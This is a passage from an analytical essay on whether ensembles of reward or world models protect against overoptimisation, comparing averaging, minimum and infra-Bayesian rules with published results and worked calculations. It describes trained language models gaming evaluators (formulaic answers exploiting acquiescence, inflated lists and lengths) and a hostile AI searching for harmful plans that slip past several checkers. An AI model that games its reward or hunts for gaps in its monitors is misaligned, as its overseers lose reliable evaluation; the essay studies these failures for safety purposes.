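Both rules beat a single model in every row, and averaging beat the minimum in every row but the first. The differences between the rules are small, but they are evidence against the idea that more caution is always better. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that the minimum was worse overall than their other rules.

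Reinforcement learning moved the responses much further from the original ones. The larger model's scores sometimes fell while training continued to raise the score it was optimising, particularly with single reward models. This happened least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues did not report the minimum here, but tested the average minus one standard deviation. The results were mixed with the smallest reward models and the weakest penalty for departing from the original behaviour.

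| Task | How the members differ | Quality with averaging | Quality with the deviation subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Fine-tuning only | −1.31 | −1.19 |
| Summaries | Pretraining | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Assistant | Fine-tuning only | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Assistant | Pretraining | 1.22 | 0.64 |

Penalising disagreement helped in both tasks when the ensemble members shared pretraining and hurt in both when they did not. Four comparisons are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that making an ensemble more varied does not necessarily make penalising disagreement worthwhile.

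The larger T5 model is an imperfect measure of quality because it was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data, to compare responses. Its comparisons showed more overoptimisation under reinforcement learning than the T5 scores did, which suggests that the T5 model shared some of the ensembles' errors.

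### Failures that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that training had exaggerated in the responses. In the assistant's preference data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but the share rose to about 50 per cent after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors easier to avoid but the summary less useful.

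Most of these habits also appeared when Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against each member separately, so combining the members could not be expected to remove them. The lists may be a partial exception, because their share reached about 50 per cent for only three of the five members. If the other two gave lists lower scores, taking the minimum score might have limited their use. It would have done little about the shorter news summaries, which every member encouraged. The ensemble in this test averaged its members' scores, so the results show that shared errors survive averaging. They also suggest that many would survive the minimum, though the test did not examine this directly.

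Eisenstein and colleagues offer an explanation that also applies to world models. An ensemble can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad cases but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves responses there, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### How well disagreement tracks error

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) measured how well disagreement between reward models indicates error. They trained an ensemble of models to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. All the models started from the same pretrained language model, but each had its own randomly initialised final layer and its own random selection of the training data.

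Gleave and Irving trained another model on the full set of human preferences and used its predicted probabilities as the correct answers. They trained the ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities. For each pair of summaries, they compared the variance of the members' predictions with how far the ensemble's prediction was from the correct one.

The rank correlation between variance and error was about 0.25 for ensembles with three members and rose to 0.36 for those with 42. Disagreement explained an estimated 13 per cent, at most, of the variation in error. In a separate test, using disagreement to choose which 4,096 comparisons to learn from worked no better than choosing at random. The ensemble was well calibrated overall, meaning it was right about as often as its confidence implied, but its members did not necessarily disagree most on the questions where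 it was most wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too similar because they came from a single pretrained model. Later results from Eisenstein and colleagues support this. Gleave and Irving also suggested that thousands of members might give adequate estimates. Adding members makes the measure of disagreement more precise, but it can't reveal an error that they all inherit from the same pretrained model.

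Gleave and Irving's figure of 0.36 is not directly comparable with the correlation in the earlier calculation. They measured the size of the error, whichever direction it went in, while the earlier correlation concerned overestimates minus underestimates. They also did not optimise anything against their ensemble, so their figure does not describe the highly rated responses that a search would find. If the two were comparable, 0.36 would fall in the range where the worst-case rule selects less consensus error than averaging but also less true value. This would fit Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that averaging usually gave slightly better responses.

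### Training against several language models

More recent work replaces trained reward models with general language models, which might be expected to share fewer errors because they come from different developers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The reward for each solution was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?"

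At first, with the model under training as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, close to the result of training with the correct answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued the training for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or asserting that it had to be right. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever is put forward.

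They then repeated the experiment with four evaluators: the Qwen model under training and fixed copies of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The responses settled into patterns that most of the evaluators endorsed even though the answers were wrong.

Their ensemble averaged the logarithms of the four probabilities, which ranks solutions by geometric mean, instead of taking the minimum as the worst-case rule would. The geometric mean penalises a strong objection more than the ordinary average does, but less than the minimum does. If three evaluators give a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, the geometric mean is 0.29 and the minimum is 0.01. Rentschler and Roberts report only that most of the evaluators endorsed the wrong solutions, so using the minimum might have delayed or prevented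 the collapse. The experiment therefore shows that errors common to most of a varied panel can survive a moderately cautious rule, but not that they would survive the strictest one.

Giving the evaluator the correct answer on some of the training problems worked much better than adding evaluators. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator had correct answers for 10 per cent of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had them for 1 per cent.

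This result also helps in interpreting a recent theorem in favour of ensembles. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the trained language model's quality and the ideal in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging removes independent errors at this rate but leaves shared error unchanged, so this convergence can be proved only under assumptions that exclude shared error. An experiment with four evaluators cannot show what happens when n is very large, but adding more evaluators with the same acquiescence bias would not remove that bias.

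### A comparison with verified answers

Afrin and Shihab, whose analysis of shared and private error appeared earlier, compared the minimum with the average. They had a small language model write up to 32 solutions to each of 320 school mathematics problems. Five judges scored the solutions, and each rule picked the one with the highest combined score. A solution counted as good only if its answer exactly matched the known one, so the measure of truth did not depend on a learned model. They kept 120 problems for the final test.

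The minimum picked a correct solution on 13 of these 120 problems (10.8 per cent) and the average on 12 (10.0 per cent), with 95 per cent intervals that overlap almost entirely. A perfect selector would have found a correct solution on about 44, so all the rules missed most of the available correct solutions.

The test is too weak to detect a modest difference between the rules. The small model solved only about 3 per cent of problems on a typical attempt, and for many problems none of the 32 solutions was correct, so every rule had to fail. The test also chose from only 32 candidates per problem, compared with the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues used. The usual measure of how far best-of-n sampling departs from the original behaviour is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 2.5 for 32 candidates and 8.4 for 12,500. A shared error that appears only in rare or highly optimised responses could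 easily be absent from a set of 32.

Afrin and Shihab did find differences in how much the winning score overstated quality. The overstatement was larger under every other rule than under the average, except for one that weighted the judges by how their errors varied together. The larger overstatement under the minimum is not enough to show that caution leads to shared error, because an unusually small gap can also make the winning score overstate quality.

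The earlier calculation with normal distributions shows how large this second effect can be. When consensus error and gap are uncorrelated, the averaging planner overrates its choice by 1.41 relative to the average plan, and all of that is consensus error. The worst-case planner, which scores each plan by its lowest prediction, overrates its choice by 2.31 relative to the average plan, but only half of that, 1.15, is consensus error. The other half arises because the chosen plan has a smaller gap than the average plan. The worst-case planner's score can therefore be more inflated than the averaging planner's even when its chosen plan has less consensus error.

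Afrin and Shihab's audit also shows that results can depend on how truth is measured. They compared two learned judges from different model families, both outside the ensemble. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the same response can look like a success under one judge and a failure under the other. Results measured only by another learned model therefore deserve less confidence than results checked against verified answers.

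### Learned value models

Value networks are closer to the models that a planner uses, because they predict how much reward will follow an action. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) starts from a common method that trains two such networks and uses the lower prediction, then increases the number of networks to N. It shows that the lowest of the N predictions is roughly their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation, where the multiple depends on N.

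If the predictions vary independently and normally, that multiple is 0.56 for two networks, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. A larger ensemble therefore makes the planner more cautious even if the models disagree by the same amount. A planner with a hundred similar models will reject a good plan over a disagreement that would have little effect on a planner with two.

Researchers are still developing the worst-case rule. Like Coste and colleagues, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest of several reward estimates, which it derives from separately trained language models. For planning with learned world models, the most relevant comparison is still that of Lu and colleagues, in which averaging without a penalty did best on fixed sets of plans.

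### What the results imply for the comparison with averaging

None of these studies reports the consensus error of the chosen option under both rules, which is the quantity that would settle the comparison. But their measurements of true quality place a limit on it. Let m be the option that averaging chooses and w the option that the minimum chooses from the same candidates. By definition, m has the highest average score, so

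T(m) + c(m) ≥ T(w) + c(w),

where c is the consensus error. Rearranging gives

c(w) − c(m) ≤ T(m) − T(w).

If the action chosen by the minimum has more consensus error than the one chosen by averaging, its true quality is lower by at least the difference. A test in which the minimum loses no true quality on average therefore rules out additional consensus error on average. Any loss may not be due to shared error, because the minimum also rejects good options when the models disagree about them.

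This makes it possible to separate the evidence on whether shared errors survive from the evidence on whether the minimum selects more of them.

| Study | Do shared errors survive? | Does the minimum select more consensus error than averaging? |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Barely tested, since the set-up leaves few sources of shared error | Probably not under PPO, where the minimum gave higher quality |
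| Eisenstein and colleagues | Yes, under averaging | No in 3 of 12 comparisons; in the other 9, by at most 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Gleave and Irving | Indirect evidence, from weak tracking of error | Not tested |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Yes, under an average of logarithms | Not tested |
| Afrin and Shihab | Not directly tested | Not in the sample of 120 problems |

The figures for Eisenstein and colleagues come from best-of-n sampling with both kinds of ensemble and use the larger T5 model's scores as the truth. On the same scale, with the largest reward models and different pretraining, averaging improved the Reddit summaries by 0.25 over a single model, and taking the minimum improved them by 0.15. The upper limit of 0.10 is therefore not negligible, but the actual difference in consensus error could be zero or negative. If the ensemble and the larger model use different scales, part of the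 calculated error will come from that difference.

The limit is less exact for Coste and colleagues' PPO results because it assumes that the search finds the option with the highest average score. Reinforcement learning only approximates this, and a rule that is easier to optimise might do better for that reason alone. The limit applies to the problems Afrin and Shihab tested, provided both rules used the same calibrated scores, but a lead of one problem is little evidence of how the rules would compare on others.

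Averages can also hide the errors that matter most to a worst-case planner. One rule could have less consensus error on average than another and still choose a disastrous option slightly more often. None of the studies includes options that are both rare and extremely bad, and none reports how often the chosen response's true quality was below even the lowest score.

Afrin and Shihab recorded five scores and a verified answer for each solution, which is most of what a direct test needs. One could use these records to calculate the consensus error of the solution each rule chose for each problem, although a useful test would need a more capable model to write the solutions and a much wider search. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2023) trains six models on different subsets of low-scoring designs, then searches for better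 designs using either the average or the minimum of the models' predictions. This puts more strain on the models because the search has to go beyond the training data to succeed, and the results can be checked against the true objective function. One could also train a second set of six models on identical data and compare the consensus errors of the designs each rule chooses. This would show whether the difference between the rules changes as the models share more of their error.

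## The reply that exploitation without knowledge is only selection

Even if better experiments showed that worst-case planning selects more shared error than averaging does, one could object that this is not exploitation, because a planner would have to know something about an error to exploit it. A planner that has only its models' predictions cannot distinguish a shared error from a real benefit, since both raise its scores. It selects actions for their high scores, and it selects shared errors only because they make some of those scores high.

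In the shipping example, the predictions for the coastal route are the same whether or not there is a sandbank, so a worst-case planner picks the route in either case. An adversary, which knows the true values and deliberately picks a plan that the models misjudge, would pick it only if the sandbank existed. One can therefore test whether a planner aims at errors by changing the truth while keeping every prediction the same, and if its choice doesn't change, it isn't aiming at them.

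Yudkowsky accepts this point, although he gives the closest published version of the argument that caution fails. He describes the search as neutral, unlike an evil genie that looks for ways to grant a wish badly.

Suppose a planner draws candidate plans independently from some population and chooses among them using only the models' predictions. The chance that the chosen plan is harmful is then the share of harmful plans among all plans in that population with the same predictions. If a thousand harmless plans have the same predictions as one disastrous plan that every model overrates, the planner is unlikely to choose the disastrous one.

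*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a post about when to assume that things will go as badly as possible, draws the same distinction for AI systems. If a hostile AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers, the AI will probably find a devastating action that they miss, even if few such actions exist. Training, by contrast, adjusts a model in small steps to improve its performance, not to make it dangerous. The risk of getting a dangerous model therefore depends on how common such models are among those that training might find, rather than on whether any exist. If half of them were safe, there would be a 50 per cent chance of getting a safe one.

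The post adds that the two situations require different arguments. Against an adversary, anyone who dismisses a harmful action as far-fetched has to show that no such action exists or that the adversary could not find it. Without an adversary, people should argue about the distribution of outcomes.

A planner that only looks for high scores resembles training more than it resembles the hostile AI. But neither training nor planning selects at random, so the relevant frequency is how often every included model misjudges a high-scoring plan. This can be very different from how often they all misjudge plans in general.

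### How often a neutral search picks a harmful plan

In the earlier count, 9,900 harmless plans and 5 harmful ones passed all the models. Suppose a planner ranks these 9,905 plans by the lowest benefit that any model predicts for each. Suppose also that within each group these scores are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, though the two groups may have different averages. The calculation below is new, and its numbers are illustrative.

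| How the plan is chosen | Chance that it is harmful |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.05% |
| Highest score, if harmful plans look one standard deviation worse | 0.0007% |
| Highest score, if harmful plans look like the rest | 0.05% |
| Highest score, if harmful plans look one standard deviation better | 1.5% |
| Highest score, if harmful plans look two standard deviations better | 17% |
| Highest score, if harmful plans look three standard deviations better | 66% |
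| By an adversary | 100% |

If the harmful plans score like the rest, picking the highest score is no more dangerous than picking at random. If they score two standard deviations higher, the risk is more than 300 times as high, although the planner knows no more than before. The word "only" in the reply is therefore misleading, because selection alone can raise the risk this much. The adversary always succeeds, and would even if only one harmful plan passed.

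Bayes' rule shows where the increase comes from. Let x be a plan's score, measured in standard deviations above the harmless average, and let d be the amount by which the harmful plans score higher on average. Then

odds that the plan is harmful = (5 / 9,900) · exp(dx − d²/2).

If d is zero, the exponential equals 1, so the score gives no information about harm. If d is 2, the chance that a plan is harmful is 2.7 per cent at a score of 3, 17 per cent at a score of 4, and 60 per cent at a score of 5.

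A wider search finds plans with higher scores, so it raises the risk of picking a harmful plan if harmful plans look better. With a hundred times as many plans of each kind, harmful plans are as rare as before, but the chance of picking one rises from 17 to 65 per cent when d is 2. When d is zero, the chance stays at 0.05 per cent.

Harmful plans might look better because precautions cost money. If the models include the cost of a precaution but not the danger it prevents, every plan that skips the precaution looks better by the amount saved. Other omissions have no such effect, and some harmful plans look worse because they are wasteful.

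The worst-case rule can also create the difference itself. Suppose average predictions are distributed the same way among harmful and harmless plans. The models agree about every harmful plan, but the lowest prediction for each harmless plan is two standard deviations below its average. An averaging planner will then pick a harmful plan 0.05 per cent of the time, and a worst-case planner 17 per cent of the time. If the models instead disagree about the harmful plans and agree about the harmless ones, the worst-case planner's risk is almost zero. The reply that this is only selection is equally true of both planners in both cases, so it cannot show which is safer.

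### A limit on how far the scores can mislead

A high chance of picking an overrated plan matters less if no plan is overrated by much. Afrin and Shihab prove a version of the earlier limit on the chosen option's error for a search that picks, from K candidates, the one with the highest average score from several judges. Leaving aside any constant that raises all the scores equally, the limit is

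√(2v log K),

where log is the natural logarithm and v, for normal errors, is the variance of the average score's error. With v = 1, the limit is 3.03 for 100 candidates and 5.26 for a million. The average loss in true quality, compared with the best candidate, is at most twice the limit.

In the earlier example of two judging panels, enlarging panel A from five judges to a hundred leaves the limit for 100 candidates at about 15, because its judges' errors are mostly shared. The same change lowers the limit from 7.4 to 3.4 for panel B, whose judges' errors are mostly private.

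Afrin and Shihab state the theorem for averages, but their proof bounds the largest error among all K candidates, so the bound holds however a candidate is chosen. It also holds for a worst-case planner, whose score for a plan cannot exceed the average prediction for that plan. It holds even for an adversary choosing from K randomly drawn candidates, but may not hold if the adversary designs the candidates itself.

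The theorem assumes that the errors have light tails, meaning that large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer. Measuring the variance of the errors does not establish this, as Afrin and Shihab acknowledge. In the earlier example, the models predict 9,990 plans perfectly and overrate ten others by 10, so the variance of the errors is only about 0.1. Putting v = 0.1 into the formula gives a limit of 1.4 for 10,000 plans, but the chosen plan's score is 10 too high. The formula is correct only with a much larger v, which someone who had not yet seen one of the ten overrated plans would have no reason to use.

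Knowing that values have a fixed range does not help much either. If all values lie between 0 and 1, as they do for Cohen and Hutter's agent, no error can exceed 1. Without further information about the errors, the smallest safe choice of v is also 1. The formula then gives a limit of 1.18 for just two candidates, which is higher than any possible error.

The limit also applies to a search that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, but only if the next candidate's error, given everything observed so far, still averages zero and has equally light tails. A search that improves its best plan step by step can easily violate this condition. Once it has found the coastal route, it will try small variations on it, and most of them will cross the same sandbank. The next candidate's expected error is then close to the previous plan's error rather than zero, so the limit no longer holds,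 even though the planner still has no knowledge of the sandbank.

### When harder selection lowers the true value

An overestimate need not make the choice worse, so the conditions for real damage need a separate argument. Among plans with score V,

expected true value = V − expected error at that score.

If the expected error is the same at every score, a plan that scores one unit higher is worth one unit more on average. If the expected error rises by half a unit over that interval, the plan is worth half a unit more. Selecting for a higher score lowers the expected true value only where the expected error rises faster than the score.

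*Constructing Goodhart*, a post about why optimising a measure can do damage, quotes John Maxwell's strong defence of selection. He argues that if a measure consists of the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, maximising the measure is still best, because its highest values tend to occur where both the noise and the goal are high. The post concludes that optimising a measure does no harm unless one makes much more substantive assumptions.

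This holds for normal noise but not for all noise. A normal error with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million cases. If the error instead has a heavy tail, such as a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, it exceeds 5 once in 125 cases.

The tails of the distributions determine how a very high score usually divides between true value and error. Suppose a score of 10 is the sum of a true value and an independent error with the same distribution. If both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as 0 and 10. If both have a heavy-tailed density proportional to 1/(1 + x)⁴, a split of 0 and 10 is about 115 times as likely as an even one, so a very high score usually comes almost entirely from either the true value or the error. If only the error has a heavy tail, a very high score nearly always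 comes almost entirely from the error.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* states the result for independent true values and errors. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, then as the score threshold rises, the expected true value of the plans above it approaches that of an average plan. If the error has a tail lighter than exponential, as a normal distribution does, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of those plans rises without limit.

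Independence also guarantees that a plan selected for its high score is no worse on average than a random plan, however heavy the tail of the error. For any given error, a high score requires the true value to exceed some threshold, which can only raise the average true value. Under independence, a "catastrophic" result in the post's sense therefore means only that the planner does no better than chance.

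Selecting so strictly that the result is no better than chance can still be worse than stopping earlier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 with independent power-law errors. Moderate selection raises the expected true value, but stricter selection brings it back down to the average of 0.5. With exponential errors, whose tails are heavier than normal but lighter than power-law, the expected true value rises and then levels off, at about 0.99 if the errors average 0.01.

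Selection can do worse than chance when errors depend on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove two results for such errors in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier proved a more extreme one.

| Errors | Relation to the true value | Expected true value as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Independent | Rises without limit |
| Exponential | Independent; true value between 0 and 1 | Levels off below 1 |
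| Power law | Independent; true value between 0 and 1 | Rises, then falls back to 0.5 |
| Normal | Correlated with a normal true value that varies more than the errors | Rises without limit |
| Power law | Large errors go with low true values; true value never below 0 | Falls towards 0 |
| Power law, same average and variance for every true value | Tail is heaviest for the worst plans; true value has no lower limit | Falls without limit |

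In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example with power-law errors, the true value averages 1 across all plans. Among plans that score above 100, the true value averages about one ten-thousandth if the chance of an error above x is 1/x², and one hundred-millionth if that chance is 1/x⁴. The lighter tail gives a worse result because, in their set-up, an equally large error then requires a much lower true value. They say that they have not considered malicious or adversarial players, so knowledge of the errors plays no part in the result.

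El-Mhamdi and Hoang's last result also shows a weakness in penalties for uncertainty. The error has the same average and variance for every plan and differs only in its tail, which is heaviest for the worst plans. A penalty based on the error's variance would therefore lower all scores equally.

Selection can do damage even if all the distributions are normal. Suppose the true value has a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.75. A plan's expected true value then falls by a quarter of a unit for each unit its score rises, so a plan that scores 4 above average is, on average, 1 worse than a random plan. Majka and El-Mhamdi's reassuring result doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the true value varies more than the error.

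More accurate predictions for the best plans can make selection less effective. In an example from a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Plans with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans are scored exactly. If every plan had independent errors of that size, the expected true value would rise by 0.2 for each unit of score. In the example, it never gets far above 1, however high the score, because mediocre plans with large positive errors outscore excellent ones. (The comment puts the limit at 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.)

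Real errors are unlikely to be independent of true values. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests that complicated or highly optimised plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate, though some good plans, such as those with formal proofs, may be easier to check. Omitted harms depend on true values almost by definition, because a greater harm lowers the true value and raises the error by the same amount. This dependence does damage when the omitted harms grow with the predicted benefit, but not by itself. If the models omit a harm that averages 5 at every score, a plan that scores 100 is worth 95 on average and a plan that scores 90 is worth 85, so the higher-scoring plan is still better on average.

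*Constructing Goodhart* gives a reason to expect such harms. A nail factory that tries to make as many nails as possible can at first improve its machines without any drawback. Once it has made all such improvements, it can make more nails only by giving up something else, such as their size. According to the post, most real systems have already made the easy improvements. A reader's comment reduces the idea to two quantities, x and y, which satisfy x² + y² = 2. The goal is to maximise x + y, but the planner can measure only x. From the best point, where x and y both equal 1, raising x to about 1.41 reduces y to zero and the total from 2 to about 1.41. If every model in a worst-case planner's set leaves out y, relying on the lowest prediction does not prevent this loss.

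Using several models can help if their heavy-tailed errors are private. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that an average of independent measures is as heavy-tailed as the most heavy-tailed of them. Taking the lowest prediction works better. Suppose the chance that a model's private error exceeds x is 1/x³. One error of 50 is enough to raise the average of five models by 10, and the chance that at least one of the five has an error that large is about 4 in 100,000. The lowest prediction is too high by more than 10 only if all five errors exceed 10, and the chance of that is one in a million billion. As before, this advantage disappears if the errors are shared.

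One of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations shows how badly a neutral search can do. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure used to select the algorithm underestimates this drift but is otherwise correct. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, had a true value of only 986, while the best version had a true value of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider the example too simple to be compelling evidence about real systems.

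Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a related theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* about language models trained to earn a high learned reward, with a penalty for departing from their original behaviour. If the error in the reward has a heavy tail, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model. Because the theorem shows only that such policies exist, a defender of the reply can fairly ask how often training would find one.

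### When the truth enters the search

The reply assumes that the truth affects the planner's choice only through its models' predictions, but this can fail if the planner learns something that none of its models express. Suppose all the shipping company's models ignore the effect of heavy cargo on a ship's stability, and the planner learns of this omission from other records. Extra cargo always raises the predicted profit, so the planner can now go straight to overloading the ships, which an uninformed search might never have tried. It could equally use this knowledge to avoid dangerous loads. Its choice depends on whether its designers reward it for high predictions or for good outcomes.

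The planner can also remain ignorant while another agent supplies the plans. In the example with ten human checkers, the hostile AI needs only one harmful action that all of them miss. Suppose ten models check each plan, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of missing its danger. The chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million, so a planner that comes across one harmful plan will almost certainly reject it. But an agent that can invent a million different harmful plans and test them on copies of the models has a 99.7 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes.

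In that case the models' errors need no shared cause, because the agent can search for plans on which their separate errors happen to coincide. The worst-case planner then picks the best-looking plan from the agent's list, and its own lack of motive to exploit the errors does not make that plan safe. This is the danger in Bengio and colleagues' open problem about an agent that learns loopholes in a risk estimator.

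Feedback from real outcomes can have a similar effect even if no agent understands what is going on. Suppose some captains save money by dumping waste at sea, and none of the models predicts the damage. If the company repeats whatever has earned the most, dumping will spread from voyage to voyage. The company's plans then depend on the fact that dumping pays, which no model contains. If the company also had to pay for the damage, the same feedback would make dumping disappear. The reply therefore does not apply to planners that learn from such feedback, although the feedback does not always make them more dangerous.

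Where the truth does not enter the search in any of these ways, the reply is right that a worst-case planner does not search for shared errors, and the planner should not be expected to find every flaw that an adversary would. The reply also rightly raises the question of how often harmful plans are chosen, but a low share of harmful plans overall does not answer it, because the share among the highest-scoring plans may be hundreds of times larger. Nor does the reply set a limit on harm, since selection alone can push the true value below that of a random plan when the expected error rises faster than the score, and the models' predictions cannot show whether it does.

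## Hypotheses that leave part of the world open, and penalties for wrong models

The world models discussed so far assign a definite value to every plan, including plans unlike anything in their data. Selecting plans by these values can do damage partly because some of the values are too high. If the models could leave a value unspecified where they have no information, the planner would have no overly high prediction to act on there. Alternatively, a planner can keep ordinary models but lower its scores in case all the models are wrong. Both approaches assume less than realizability, but each still misses some errors that all the models share.

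### Incomplete hypotheses

An agent can't hold an exact model of a world that is larger than itself and contains other agents as complex as itself. The post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives this as the main reason to give up realizability. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor introduced in 2020, replaces exact models with incomplete hypotheses, which constrain part of the world's behaviour and leave the rest open.

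An exact model is a single probability distribution over what will happen. An incomplete hypothesis is the set of all distributions that satisfy certain constraints. Suppose an agent observes an endless sequence of binary digits in which every second digit is 0. A hypothesis can fix those digits at 0 and allow any distribution over the others. The agent can then use the pattern without an exact model of the rest.

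The value of plan a under a hypothesis H is the lowest expected utility that any distribution in H gives it:

value of a under H = min over p in H of E_p[U(a)].

The agent also has a prior, which gives each hypothesis H_i a weight w_i. It picks the plan with the highest weighted average of these values:

Σ w_i · (value of a under H_i).

The agent therefore averages across hypotheses, as a Bayesian would, but assumes the worst within each one. The worst-case assumption handles what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where there is no basis for assigning probabilities. The rule reduces to ordinary expected utility if every hypothesis contains one distribution, and to maximin if a single hypothesis contains all the world models. The full theory also specifies how to update on evidence, but a single choice doesn't require this.

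### A plan that no hypothesis describes

Suppose the shipping company can use a surveyed route or an unsurveyed northern passage, and the worst possible outcome is the loss of the ship, worth −100. The surveyed route earns 60 in good weather and 10 in a storm. Under one hypothesis, the chance of a storm on the surveyed route is at most 10 per cent, and under another it is at most 20 per cent. Neither hypothesis constrains what happens in the passage. The company also has three ordinary models, fitted to surveyed waters, that extrapolate to the passage and predict good profits there.

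| How the company scores the routes | Surveyed route | Northern passage |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of three ordinary models | 50 | 75 |
| Storm chance at most 10 per cent, passage open | 55 | −100 |
| Storm chance at most 20 per cent, passage open | 50 | −100 |
| Average of the two hypotheses, equally weighted | 52.5 | −100 |

If ice in the passage would sink the ship, the worst-case planner with ordinary models loses the ship. The infra-Bayesian planner takes the surveyed route, although none of its hypotheses mentions ice. It gives the passage a low score because its hypotheses don't rule out a disaster there.

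This works only because the hypotheses constrain one route more than the other. Under a hypothesis that left everything open, both routes would have a value of −100. Giving that hypothesis a weight of 5 per cent would lower the surveyed route's score from 52.5 to about 45 and leave the passage at −100, so the company would still choose the surveyed route. Under a strict maximin rule across hypotheses, including it would reduce every plan to −100, leaving the planner no basis for choosing. The surveyed route scores well only because both hypotheses rule out losing the ship there. If they instead allowed a probability of loss of up to one in a thousand, the route's value would fall by only 0.16.

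Averaging across hypotheses also weakens the protection, which holds only if the hypotheses that leave conditions in the passage open keep enough weight. Suppose that under a third hypothesis unsurveyed water is like surveyed water, and the passage is worth 80 and the surveyed route 55. The company chooses the passage if this hypothesis has more than about 86 per cent of the weight. At 90 per cent, the passage averages 62 and the surveyed route about 55, even though the other two hypotheses leave conditions in the passage open.

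### A false constraint in every hypothesis

An incomplete hypothesis gives a guarantee by the same one-line argument as before. If the true distribution p* belongs to H, then

E_p*[U(a)] ≥ min over p in H of E_p[U(a)].

An incomplete hypothesis only has to avoid ruling out the truth, which is a much weaker requirement than realizability. It may therefore be right even if no exact model in the set is.

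The guarantee fails if every hypothesis contains a false constraint that matters to the plan. Suppose they all take the depth of the coastal route from the chart that omits the sandbank. They may leave the weather, the fuel price and the demand for the cargo open, but in every distribution they contain, the ship clears the bottom. If the lowest value for the coastal route is 55 under every hypothesis and the true value is 20, the planner overrates the route by 35, just as it did when three ordinary models shared the error in their predictions.

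Designers can't avoid this by removing all the constraints, because a plan needs some constraints to score above the worst possible outcome. Each constraint that raises a plan's score is a claim about the world that could be false. Incomplete hypotheses let designers limit these claims to matters where they have good evidence.

*Performance guarantees* describes a more elaborate failure of this kind. An agent keeps receiving messages in Morse code that promise a long run of rewards if it first accepts a small loss on every turn. The promise is true in every hypothesis that makes such messages likely. The agent accepts the losses, receives no reward, and then gets another message promising the rewards at a later date. An ordinary Bayesian with a suitable prior can be fooled like this for a substantial part of its life, and the post argues that an infra-Bayesian agent might be too. The prior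 has to be contrived, and the post leaves open whether a more natural one would prevent the problem.

### What the guarantee covers

In the comments on Kosoy and Diffractor's introduction, a reader questioned the use of worst cases. The reader argued that they might, in the worst case, have a stroke in the next few seconds, but that this is a poor basis for choosing a policy. They anticipated the answer that there is no average case to use instead, and replied that if some possibilities lie outside the hypotheses, the agent doesn't have the worst case either, so the problem is "simplified, but not gone".

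The response was that the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. One of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly. This answers the complaint about strokes but not the point about missing hypotheses, because the limit is a constraint that might be false.

In another comment, one of the theory's developers stated the guarantee more exactly. If the agent's hypotheses are learnable and the true environment satisfies one of them, then in the long run the agent obtains at least the expected utility it could secure under that hypothesis. The reader's objection therefore stands for environments that satisfy none of the hypotheses. But the guarantee covers many environments that the agent could never model exactly, so the problem is smaller in an important way.

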